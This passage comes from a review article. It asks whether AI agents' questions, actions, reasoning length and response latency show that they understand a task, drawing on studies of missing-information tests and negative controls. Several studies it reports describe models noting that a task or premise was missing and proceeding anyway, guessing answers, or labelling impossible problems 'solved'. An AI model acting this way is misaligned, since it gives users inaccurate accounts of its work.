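| CLARITI, full training | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

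CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 but led to about the same number of fixes. The difference was 1.2 points, or three bugs. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 asked almost the same number of questions, but GPT-5's led to 15 more fixes. Among the partly trained versions, the one that asked 2.2 questions did much better than the one that asked 2.5.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that GPT-5 is better than CLARITI at spotting gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to detect, so CLARITI's shorter list is not a sign that it understood the code better. CLARITI already asked only 1.5 questions on average after learning from examples, and the rewards raised that number to 3.0. For one bug report, GPT-5 nano asked only for information already in the report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the complete report could not answer, and CLARITI asked nothing. Someone who saw only that CLARITI asked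 no questions might conclude that it had all the information it needed.

### What the agent asks, and when

The content of an agent's questions is better evidence than their number, because researchers can compare the content with the information they removed. If they delete the word "PDF" from a request to repair the PDF export, an agent that asks "PDF or spreadsheet?" has identified what is missing. "Can you give me more details?" would suit any request, so it shows little about what the agent noticed. A question also shows little if the agent received no readable instruction.

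The content of CLARITI's questions helps explain its results. About 26% of them were about the error itself, such as requests for a message or a screenshot of the faulty output, compared with 10% of GPT-5's and 6% of GPT-5 nano's. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of information was the most closely associated with successful fixes, although the margins of error in their ranking overlapped.

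Pu and colleagues used a language model to check what their agents asked. In 41% of runs with at least one question, it flagged the agent for asking about the wrong thing, for example by overlooking a critical gap. The figure was 58% in failed runs. A simple ask rate would count all of these runs as successful detections of missing information.

The content of the questions also shows how unreliable it is to count them. The most common fault Pu and colleagues found was bundling several questions into one. Similarly, GPT-5 asked the simulated bug reporter, in a single question, for the versions of three programs, the operating system and the command used to build a document. That counts as one question, although the user has to look up five things.

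Even a well-targeted question may not improve the result. *CLEAT* measures the value of a question by running a task from the same point in two ways. In one, the agent asks the question and gets an answer. In the other, it continues as it normally would, and may still ask something later. The value of the question is the average difference in results, minus any penalty for asking. Suppose a travel agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but not help with the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline could settle it.

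Deliberately removing information can show whether a question was necessary, which the logs of everyday coding sessions could not, but the result applies only to a particular agent at a particular point. Even an excellent question has no value if the agent ignores the reply, and the same question can become less useful once the agent has learned to find the information itself.

The timing of a question could add to the evidence. If an agent asks which export to repair before editing anything, it may have recognised the ambiguity in time to avoid wasted work. If it asks after ten minutes of editing the spreadsheet export, it may have started on a guess, or it may have just found the PDF export in a file it had no earlier reason to open. To distinguish these two explanations, a researcher has to know what the agent had read before it asked.

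There is less evidence about when models ask questions than about what they ask. For each model, Pu and colleagues' checker flagged problems with timing or strategy in at most 4% of the runs in which the model asked questions. CLARITI has to ask all its questions before the work begins.

### Simulated users

Simulated users make these experiments easy to repeat, but they are unusually cooperative. The one in *LHAW* is always available and can see the deleted information. For two of the three benchmarks, Pu and colleagues told it to find what is missing and supply the exact details. It might therefore give the missing colour in reply to a vague request for "more details", which would make a poor question look productive. On MCP-Atlas, they told it to give only information from the original task and otherwise to say it was unsure or could not remember.

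Real users know different things from simulated ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable only if the complete bug report contains the answer. The person who wrote the report might be able to look up a software version it doesn't mention. They might also be unable to explain an error message they copied from a colleague. Real users can also change their goals during a task, and *CLEAT* acknowledges that its results may not carry over to those who do.

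The burden that questions place on the user is also simulated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to a sentence describing the user as very busy, but no one lost any time or patience. Such experiments can show that an agent adjusts to a stated burden, but not whether it asks questions at the right rate for the person it works for.

Deleting information can also leave clues that an ordinary omission would not. In the spreadsheet task, one instruction was originally to centre every value horizontally in its cell. After the deletion, it read "make sure all cell values are in their cells", wording odd enough to prompt a question by itself. Pu and colleagues found that agents did worse when vague wording such as "a specific shade of blue" replaced a detail than when the detail was deleted. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 19.2% with vague replacements and 29.6% with deletions. They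 suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

Wen and colleagues checked whether their shortened questions looked natural. They paired each one with a question a researcher had typed and asked a language model which of the two a person had written. The model was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, only slightly better than chance.

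## Unreadable tasks and questions that cannot be answered

Researchers can run a negative control on a behavioural proxy by taking away what there is to understand. A laboratory testing blood samples for a virus will usually test plain water too. If the water comes up positive, the test is reacting to something other than the virus, and the positive blood samples are also in doubt. Similarly, if an agent behaves much the same with no task as with one, its behaviour is poor evidence that it has understood the task.

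A negative control removes the whole task, or the one fact needed to answer a question, whereas deleting a colour or a file name leaves most of the task intact.

Removing part of a prompt can easily fail to make it unanswerable. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, then audited 33 of the shortened prompts. Fourteen were still answerable, so a model that answered them had done nothing wrong. Failing a negative control is strong evidence against a proxy, but a proxy that passes may still be a bad one, since an agent can react to an obviously broken message and miss a subtler gap.

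### Acting on "xxxx"

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded agent runs and replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx". Of these, 150 came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where an agent finds and moves objects; 150 from ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments; and 100 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent could still see its past actions and their results, its current surroundings and its available actions. It was told to write out its thinking and then either choose an action or ask the user a question.

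Five models each gave ten responses at each of the 400 moments, for a total of 20,000. The table shows how often the models went ahead with an ordinary action.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

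Almost all the other responses asked for the task, either by questioning the user or by using ScienceWorld's command for looking it up. That command may partly explain why two of the models asked so much more often in ScienceWorld.

These rates show that acting without hesitation is weak evidence that an agent has a readable task. Suppose the agent always acts when it can read the task, and an observer initially thinks it equally likely to have a readable task or "xxxx". If the agent acts on "xxxx" with probability p, the probability that it had a readable task, given that it acted, is 1/(1 + p). Seeing GPT-5.6-Sol act therefore raises this probability from 50% to 55% in ALFWorld, 51% in WebShop and 73% in ScienceWorld. The figures would be lower if the agent sometimes asked questions about readable tasks. The agent may also fail to understand a task that it can read.

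The agents acted more often when the context suggested an obvious next step. Liu and colleagues compared moments where the record pointed to a particular follow-up, such as opening a closed safe after picking up a phone and walking to the safe, with moments where the agent still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure. They left out moments that fitted neither group. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in the first group and 28.9% in the second. In ScienceWorld, the rates were 60.2% and 1.8%.

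By the same formula, an action from GPT-5.6-Sol at an open choice in ScienceWorld would raise the chance that the task was readable to 98%. An action can therefore be good evidence when only the task could have determined what to do, but it is almost no evidence halfway through a routine. The WebShop results are a reason not to rely on this, because GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 89.2% of responses there even when it had not yet selected every product option. The two groups may also differ in ways other than the cue, since Liu and colleagues sorted existing moments and did not add or remove cues.

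Some models wrote that the task was missing and then acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 ordinary actions in WebShop and acknowledged the missing requirements in 920 of them. A language model labelled all 920 as dependent on the missing details. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains, where the previous action had selected grey. It wrote that nobody had stated the goal and that grey must have been a requirement, then bought the curtains.

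GPT-5.6-Sol made such an acknowledgement in under 3% of its actions, but it returned a median of 106 characters of analysis, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The difference may reflect how much text each developer exposes rather than what each model detected.

### Long answers to questions that have none

The second negative control tests reasoning length. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define a missing-premise question as one that had a single valid answer before a fact was removed. They made 582 of them from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by deleting one number from each problem and checking by hand that it had become unsolvable. In one of the original problems, the task is to work out how many metres James runs in a week from the length of a sprint, the number of sprints per session and the number of sessions per week.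 If any one of those numbers is missing, the problem has no answer.

They also made 58 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and built two easier sets. One consists of formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?". The other pairs a story with a question from a different story. For example, the model reads about Paco's cookies and is then asked how many pencils "she" has.

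The table gives the average length of the whole response, in tokens, for some of the models on the GSM8K questions. A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the premise.

| Model | Complete question | Premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
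| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a number was missing, the ordinary models wrote slightly less, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Most of the reasoning models also abstained less often than the ordinary models did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on unanswerable school arithmetic, nearly the same as the 3,200 it wrote on complete competition problems. Token count alone therefore does not distinguish an easy question with a number missing from a much harder one that has a solution.

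Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, but their own results don't support so broad a claim. The reasoning model o1 had the highest abstention rate of the models they tested on the GSM8K questions. On the competition problems, o1 abstained 30.8% of the time and GPT-4o 15.4%. It can take real mathematics to see that a fact is missing from these problems, so some of the extra length in reasoning models' responses is probably useful work. That explanation is much weaker for questions like ln(a + b), on which DeepSeek-R1 used 4,757 tokens on average and abstained 6% of the time.

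The models often expressed doubts early in their traces about whether a question could be solved. Fan and colleagues split four models' traces into paragraphs and had GPT-4o check each paragraph for such doubts. DeepSeek-R1 expressed them on 95.5% of the GSM8K questions, on average in about the second of 54 paragraphs. It then mostly went back over the question and guessed at what the user had meant. It used words like "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with four on complete questions.

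Fan and colleagues report suspicion rates only for questions with something missing, so a model that voiced doubts about every question would score as well as one that noticed what was missing. The rates would be more convincing if they were compared with rates for complete questions.

Fan and colleagues also passed the extra length on to a small ordinary model by fine-tuning it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. The model then wrote more on school arithmetic, with a larger increase when a number was missing, and abstained less. Before fine-tuning, a missing number had not made its responses longer. Fifty examples probably didn't change how well the model understood arithmetic, so it seems to have picked up a habit of writing more.

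### What has changed in 2026

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. The reasoning traces were at least as long on the unanswerable questions, with an estimated 85% probability that they were longer. This suggests a difference in length, but one much smaller than the doubling in the earlier experiments. The models needed at most about the first quarter of the trace to identify what was missing. People given a sample of the same questions spent about as long on both kinds.

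How well a model handles unanswerable questions depends heavily on what its developer rewards. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained Qwen3-8B only on problems that have answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. When about 30% of the training problems had a premise missing and the reward favoured asking for it, the missing-premise score reached 51.7 and the model kept most of its gain in arithmetic. A model can therefore improve its grasp of a subject while getting worse at spotting, or at least admitting, that a question has no answer.

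Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether a model recognises that information is missing and whether it abstains. After ordinary reinforcement learning on missing-premise questions, one Qwen3 model noted the gap in 77.8% of its reasoning traces but abstained in only 63.6% of cases, up from 21.1% before the training. The same kind of training made the reasoning substantially shorter. Two models that write different amounts about an unanswerable question may thus differ mainly in whether their developers trained them to stop.

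The best recent models do very well on a related test. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which specified a beam loaded past the point of collapse or a disk spinning fast enough to burst. These impossible problems lack no information, but part of what they ask for cannot exist. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a possible one. This is good evidence that the failure to push back is not inherent to reasoning models, although the test scored verdicts and not the length of the reasoning.

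The somewhat older Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beams, even though it calculated collapse loads accurately when asked for them separately. In some replies, it stated that the load was too high but still labelled the problem "solved". Of 40 new impossible designs, it accepted 21 when asked for a full answer with a single overall status, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the design was feasible.

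### Two ways of failing

In the "xxxx" control experiment, behaviour changes too little, because the model usually doesn't ask the question it should. In the missing-premise control, traces become much longer, which misleads a user who takes length as a sign of careful progress, since no progress is possible. The increase does carry some information. If someone already knows that a question is easy, an unusually long trace is a reason to check whether the question makes sense.

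In both cases, the content of the model's writing was often better evidence of its understanding than its actions or the length of its output. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats a failure to abstain as an answer to a different question from the one the user asked. On that view, a model that makes up James's missing number has lost track of the request. But if the model noted in the second paragraph of its trace that the number was missing, it had read the request correctly and then departed from it. The final answer alone would not show this.

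### When it is reasonable to carry on

An agent that proceeds without a readable task may be behaving sensibly. Liu and colleagues left object names, completed steps and selected options visible, and these can reveal a likely goal. An agent holding a phone in front of a closed safe loses little by opening the safe. Even the curtain purchase was somewhat reasonable, since there was presumably a reason for the earlier click on grey.

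A further experiment by Liu and colleagues shows where this defence works. They ran whole episodes with damaged task descriptions and let the agents ask for the missing requirements. In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol asked nothing in any of its 150 episodes, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, so it was mostly right not to ask. In ScienceWorld, the damage could remove the rule for which result belongs in which box, and its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. In 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full description but failed with the damaged one, the agent went ahead without asking for the task, although its surroundings had not supplied the rule.

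Another defence is that the models were doing as they were told, since a maths question implies that there is an answer and an agent's instructions are mostly about acting. Wording does matter. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models received reference material covering only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and about none of them after one added sentence told it to stay within the material. The default rate therefore shows what the model does without guidance, but is little evidence of whether it could avoid such claims.

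The main findings hold up reasonably well against this defence. Liu and colleagues explicitly offered the option to ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues told their models that information might be missing and that, if so, they should abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible, yet the traces on unanswerable questions were no shorter. Having a good reason to carry on also does not make carrying on better evidence of understanding. If a sensible agent would open the safe whether or not its task was readable, an observer who sees it open the safe cannot tell whether the task was readable.

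Results from unreadable tasks do not show that agents ignore tasks they can read. Liu and colleagues also replaced the original task with another readable one that made the next recorded action wrong. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B chose that action in only 0.6% of its ALFWorld responses. After fine-tuning on recorded agent runs, it did so in 14.3%, and another small model, Ministral-8B, went from 6.0% to 55.0%. Better formatting may explain part of these increases, because responses that the researchers' software could not parse counted as not repeating the action.

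Training Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before every action did not stop wrong actions from becoming more common as training went on. In one response, the model correctly repeated that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

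## Response latency and what a clock measures

The chatbot users who rated delayed replies as more thoughtful were probably applying a habit that works fairly well with people. People need time to read a question, think about it and respond. They also tend to make more mistakes when they have to hurry through a task, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A long pause from a colleague can therefore mean that she is taking care.

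A slow response can also mean that the person is stuck. People who know a task well tend to be faster and more accurate than beginners, so the quickest answers in a group may be the most accurate, even though each person would be less accurate if they rushed.

In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) examined when each pattern holds. They used data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in Germany who took a trial version of an international test of adult skills. The test had 49 reading tasks, such as finding the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules, and 18 problem-solving tasks set in simulated websites and office software. Each person did only some of the tasks, with no time limit, and the computer logged how long they took.

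Their model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

log-odds = baseline + person's skill + task's easiness + β × log(time)

On average, β was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving. If the logarithms are natural, people who took twice as long on an average task had about 35% lower odds of success in reading and 47% higher odds in problem solving.

Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to practice. Most adults read simple text almost automatically, so a slow answer suggests something has gone wrong, whereas problem solving takes deliberate steps that people cannot safely skip. The problem-solving tasks were also harder. An average person had a 33% chance of solving an average one, compared with 65% for an average reading task.

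The effect of time also depended on the person and the task. The table shows the average β and the β for two example person-task pairings, from a version of the model that lets β vary by both.

| Domain | Skilled person, easy task | Average | Less skilled person, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | −0.69 | +0.55 |
| Problem solving | −0.62 | +0.56 | +1.69 |

In one problem-solving task, people had to bookmark the job sites that required neither registration nor a fee. Two of the five sites qualified. Among the 182 people in this analysis, those who spent longer on the two qualifying sites did better, and those who spent longer on the page of search results did worse. Total time combined these opposite effects and had no significant relation to success.

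These are correlations, since nobody made people work faster or slower. More motivated people may have both spent longer and thought harder. Even so, a person's response time means little unless we know how hard the task was, how skilled the person was and how they spent the time.

### What makes up a model's latency

A model's latency includes several things that have no counterpart in a person's pause:

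latency = time in the queue + time to process the prompt + (output tokens × time per token) + time for tool calls

Engineers usually measure two durations, which *Niyama* (2025) defines as the time to first token and the time to last token. The first includes waiting in the queue and processing the prompt, and the second runs until the reply is complete. If a product hides the reasoning trace, the user also waits for the model to write the trace before seeing the first word.

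A model that writes 500 tokens at 25 tokens a second takes 20 seconds, as does a model that writes 1,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second. A user cannot tell from the time alone that the second model wrote twice as much.

Response latency can depend as much on time spent waiting in a queue as on time spent generating the response. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) uses a queuing model in which the average response time is the processing time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of the server's capacity in use. A job that needs 20 seconds of processing takes 40 seconds on average at 50% use and 200 seconds at 90%.

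For agents, tool calls can account for most of the response time. If the agent that repaired the PDF export ran a four-minute test suite twice, the tests took up eight of its ten minutes. Someone with the agent's log could subtract them, much as Goldhammer and colleagues separated the time spent on different web pages, but the developer at her screen would see only the ten-minute total.

### How servers speed up and slow down

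To produce each token, a server has to load the model's parameters from memory, which takes most of the time. It can spread this cost by generating tokens for many requests at once, which is called batching. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the time to write a reply as

y × (d + eB + fBx)

Here y is the number of output tokens, x is the length of the prompt, B is the number of requests in the batch, and d, e and f are constants. The time per token therefore rises with B, so the same reply can take longer at a busy time of day, when more people are using the server. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that beyond a certain batch size, larger batches add little to the server's total output while delays grow faster and faster.

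Prompt caching shortens the wait before the first token. The server keeps the intermediate results from one prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. This does not change what the model computes, so a short wait does not mean the request was easier.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that outsiders can detect caching by timing responses. They sent prompts made of 5,000 random letters to 17 providers and compared the time to first token for new prompts with the time for prompts they had just sent. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at eight providers. At seven, a prompt from one user could speed up the reply to another. At least five providers later made changes to reduce the privacy risk. The study is also a useful negative control for latency as a proxy for understanding, because response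 times differed systematically even though the prompts contained nothing to understand.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small model, the drafter, proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the rule for accepting each token. Let q be the probability the drafter gave the token and p the probability the large model gives it. The server keeps the token if p is at least q. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability p/q, and if it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. For example, if the drafter gave a word a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.6, the server keeps it 75% of the time. This rule ensures that the final text follows the large model's probabilities.

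The speed-up depends on how often the drafter's tokens are accepted. If each drafted token has an independent chance α of being accepted, and the drafter proposes four at a time, each check yields an average of 1 + α + α² + α³ + α⁴ tokens. That is 4.1 tokens when α is 0.9 and 1.9 when it is 0.5. If we ignore drafting time, a standard licence notice might therefore appear twice as fast as the same amount of unusual code.

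Speculative decoding is the one serving effect here that ties speed to the content of the reply, but only loosely. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, examined almost 100,000 drafted tokens in code, mathematics, logic and chat. Acceptance correlated only weakly with uncertainty about the next token (−0.20 to −0.15), and chat had both the highest uncertainty and the highest acceptance rate. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found that the gains also depend on how many requests the server is handling. A high acceptance rate shows that a small model could predict the text, so a wrong answer that sounds familiar could be easy to draft and arrive quickly.

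### When wrong answers take longer

Clock time can still correlate with accuracy. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, put 433 engineering questions to four models through the same commercial website, once in Persian and once in English. The table gives median response times in seconds.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Text-only questions | Questions with a figure |
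|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 89.1 | 41.2 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2 | 59.7 | 25.9 | 72.9 |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 | 94.3 | 17.4 | 133.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2 | 67.8 | 41.0 | 66.5 |

Wrong answers took longer for all four models, which Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad take as a sign that latency partly reflects difficulty. That is plausible, but the times also include queuing, network delays and any web searches. Ordinary network delays probably affect right and wrong answers alike, so they mostly average out over 866 answers per model. Figures in the questions are a more serious confound. A model has to process the image as well as the text, and all four models were 11 to 29 percentage points less accurate on questions with a figure, so the images could account for some of the extra time on wrong answers.

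A better test would compare a model's two response times on each question it got right in one language and wrong in the other, since the figure and subject matter would be the same. These questions made up between 14% and 20% of the total for each model, and the recorded times are public.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

A language model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token, except that processing earlier text takes more computation as the text gets longer. Researchers can therefore estimate the computation behind an answer by counting its tokens, without accounting for delays from queues, networks or hardware. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), for example, calculates latency as the number of output tokens divided by a fixed speed, because differences in hardware and software make clock times hard to reproduce.

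Researchers have compared token counts with human response times in reasoning tasks, and *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) makes the same comparison for visual search. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among distractors, and psychologists measure how much each added item slows them down. A red T among black Ts seems to pop out, so extra items barely slow the search, but a red T among black Ts and red Ls takes longer to find as items are added, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it.

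Wick gave models these two kinds of search with 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters and counted the tokens they wrote before answering whether a red T was present. The human response times came from about 76,000 trials in an earlier experiment. In the pop-out search, extra letters added almost nothing to the models' token counts, just as they add almost nothing to people's response times. In the harder search, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens per extra letter when the target was present. Across the 16 combinations of search type, display size and target presence, GPT-5.5's average token count correlated at 0.73 with average human response time.

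Longer traces could have come from trouble reading small letters, so Wick blurred the displays while keeping their layout. GPT-5.5 wrote more only when the blur was extreme, which suggests that legibility was not the main reason for the longer traces.

The models' token counts differed from the human pattern when the target was absent. People take longer to confirm that something isn't there because they have to check more of the display. The next table shows how much each extra item lengthened the harder search, and a version with only black letters, where the target was a T among Ls.

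| Searcher and display | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, red and black letters | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms |
| GPT-5.5, red and black letters | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8, red and black letters | 0.9 tokens | 0.1 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black letters only | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

Wick presents the reversal as a major difference between models and people, and suggests that the models may write extra text to confirm a target they have found. But the reversal disappears in the last row, where GPT-5.5 shows the human ordering, so it seems to depend on the display and is weak evidence of a general difference in how models search.

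In Wick's counting task, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right at least 96% of the time. Wick had expected them to miss further targets after finding the first, as people tend to, but found no sign of this. GPT-5.5 wrote over 1,000 tokens per trial on the most crowded displays. Wick concludes that the models stay accurate where people would lose count. But the displays never contained more than four targets, and people can often recognise up to about four items at a glance. Wick also collected no human data for this task.

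The last task used tilted and vertical bars. People easily spot a tilted bar among vertical ones but find the reverse harder. Both models had the most trouble confirming that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on these displays but wrote a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote very little in either case, and its accuracy was 51% on the all-vertical displays and 96% on the others.

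Claude Opus 4.8's results show why token counts need to be reported with accuracy. The model ran in a mode that lets it vary how much it writes before answering. When searching for a black T among black Ls, it wrote only three or four tokens per trial and was right every time. It also wrote very little when ruling out a tilted bar, but did no better than guessing.

Wick treats the token count as a measure of how much a model deliberates, but accepts that the count depends as much on training and settings as on the difficulty of the image. Wick therefore compares how each model's count grows with display size and ignores differences in the totals between models. Wick cannot rule out that the count grows because a busier image contains more to describe, rather than because the model deliberates more.

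### When an answer becomes readable inside the model

Some researchers look for differences in how a model computes a single token, which would barely affect response time. A technique called the logit lens converts the model's internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token, which shows how early in the layers the answer emerges.

*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) defined a model's "time to decision" as the layer from which the right answer stays ahead of a particular wrong one. Suppose a 32-layer model has to name the capital of Illinois. If its internal predictions favour Chicago through layer 20 and Springfield from layer 21 onwards, its time to decision is 21.

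Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models on capitals, animal categories, gender stereotypes and simple logical arguments, and two vision models on distorted pictures. The language models generally settled on an answer later in their processing when the wrong answer was tempting, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. The researchers then compared measures of this kind with people's accuracy, response times, typing and mouse movements. In many cases, the measures improved on predictions of human behaviour made from the model's final probabilities alone. In many others, they explained almost none of the variation between questions, and larger models were not consistently more human-like.

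Time to decision also combines how quickly a model reaches the right answer with whether it reaches it at all. A model that never favours the right answer gets the highest possible value, whether it wavered between the two answers or settled on the wrong one at the first layer. To calculate the measure, a researcher also has to know the right answer in advance and have access to the model's internals, so it is little use to ordinary chatbot users.

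It is also unclear how far models use more of their layers for harder problems. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that simple function words emerge in early layers and recalled facts in later ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) studied several Llama and Qwen models and found no computation that depended on a problem's complexity. The two findings are compatible, since a word could emerge early because it is common, even in the middle of a hard problem.

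*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort by the share of a response's tokens whose predictions settle only in the deeper layers. Choosing among several responses by this share worked at least as well as standard voting methods, with about half the computation. This makes the share a promising way to pick answers, but it doesn't establish that the share measures effort.

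## Reasoning length compared with human response times

Before Wick compared token counts with human response times in visual search, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) had made the same comparison for reasoning problems in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They tested whether reasoning models write more on the problems that people take longer to solve. They gave people and models the same problems, timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces.

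MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes seven types of problem. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding. In ARC, pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must work out and apply to something new. Hu and Wang (2026) later reused the six types other than ARC in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, counting arithmetic in digits and in words separately.

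| Task | What the solver has to do | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | Calculate an answer | 84 of each | 60 |
| Syllogisms | Draw a conclusion from premises | 32 | 24 |
| Logic-ALE | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Infer one relation from others, such as who is tallest | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

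There are two ways to compare people and models on such data. Within a task, a researcher asks whether the sums that take people longest are also the sums on which the model writes most. Hu and Wang calculate this as

r = correlation between log(tokens) and log(response time)

On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 2 to 4 seconds counts as much as one from 20 to 40. To compare tasks, the researcher averages the token counts and response times for each task and correlates the averages.

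Hu and Wang report that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an average correlation with human response times of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them. The within-task correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in response times unexplained (1 − 0.57² ≈ 0.68), so a long trace on one syllogism is only modest evidence that people would be slow to solve it.

The 0.97 correlation is more impressive but rests on only seven points, one for each task. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1. Even that assumes the seven tasks are a random sample of reasoning tasks, but they vary widely in difficulty. A short sum and a grid puzzle differ so much in difficulty that many crude measures of effort would rank them correctly. Hu and Wang found a correlation of about 0.89 across six tasks when they left out the grid puzzles and used two other models. The 95% confidence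 interval for that correlation runs from 0.28 to 0.99.

The amount of text in a problem is one such crude measure. People take longer to read a story than a sum, and a model often restates a problem before solving it. Of Hu and Wang's six tasks, the causal stories used the most tokens, even though they call for intuitive judgement. Text length could explain part of the match across tasks, and perhaps some of the match within them. Researchers could check this by comparing problems of the same length.

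### Three critical letters

Three critical letters followed in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. In one letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that the correlations do not show that models and people reason in similar ways. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with an adjustable effort setting, on six of the tasks under five conditions, one of which removed the trace entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks.

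Vankov and colleagues also looked at 12 one-digit and two-digit sums from the original study. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model wrote a similar number of tokens for both. They argue that if trace length reflected human-like effort, longer traces should have improved the model's answers, and two-digit sums should have needed many more tokens.

Their alternative explanation is that models train on data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions, so the models reproduce this pattern without using the extra tokens to solve the problem. They point to Brain-Score, a ranking of how closely image-recognition models match the brain. Researchers who manipulated the images found that the predictions had depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

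The accuracy result is weaker evidence against the original study than it first appears, because it concerns whether the model needs its trace, not whether the trace gets longer as problems get harder. A trace cannot improve the answer to a sum the model can already do in one step, but the model may still write a longer trace for a harder sum.

On harder questions, the reasoning trace can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) interrupted Qwen3-14B as it worked on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Its accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. This suggests that Vankov and colleagues might have found a larger effect with harder tasks, although they used a different model and varied its effort setting instead of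 interrupting it.

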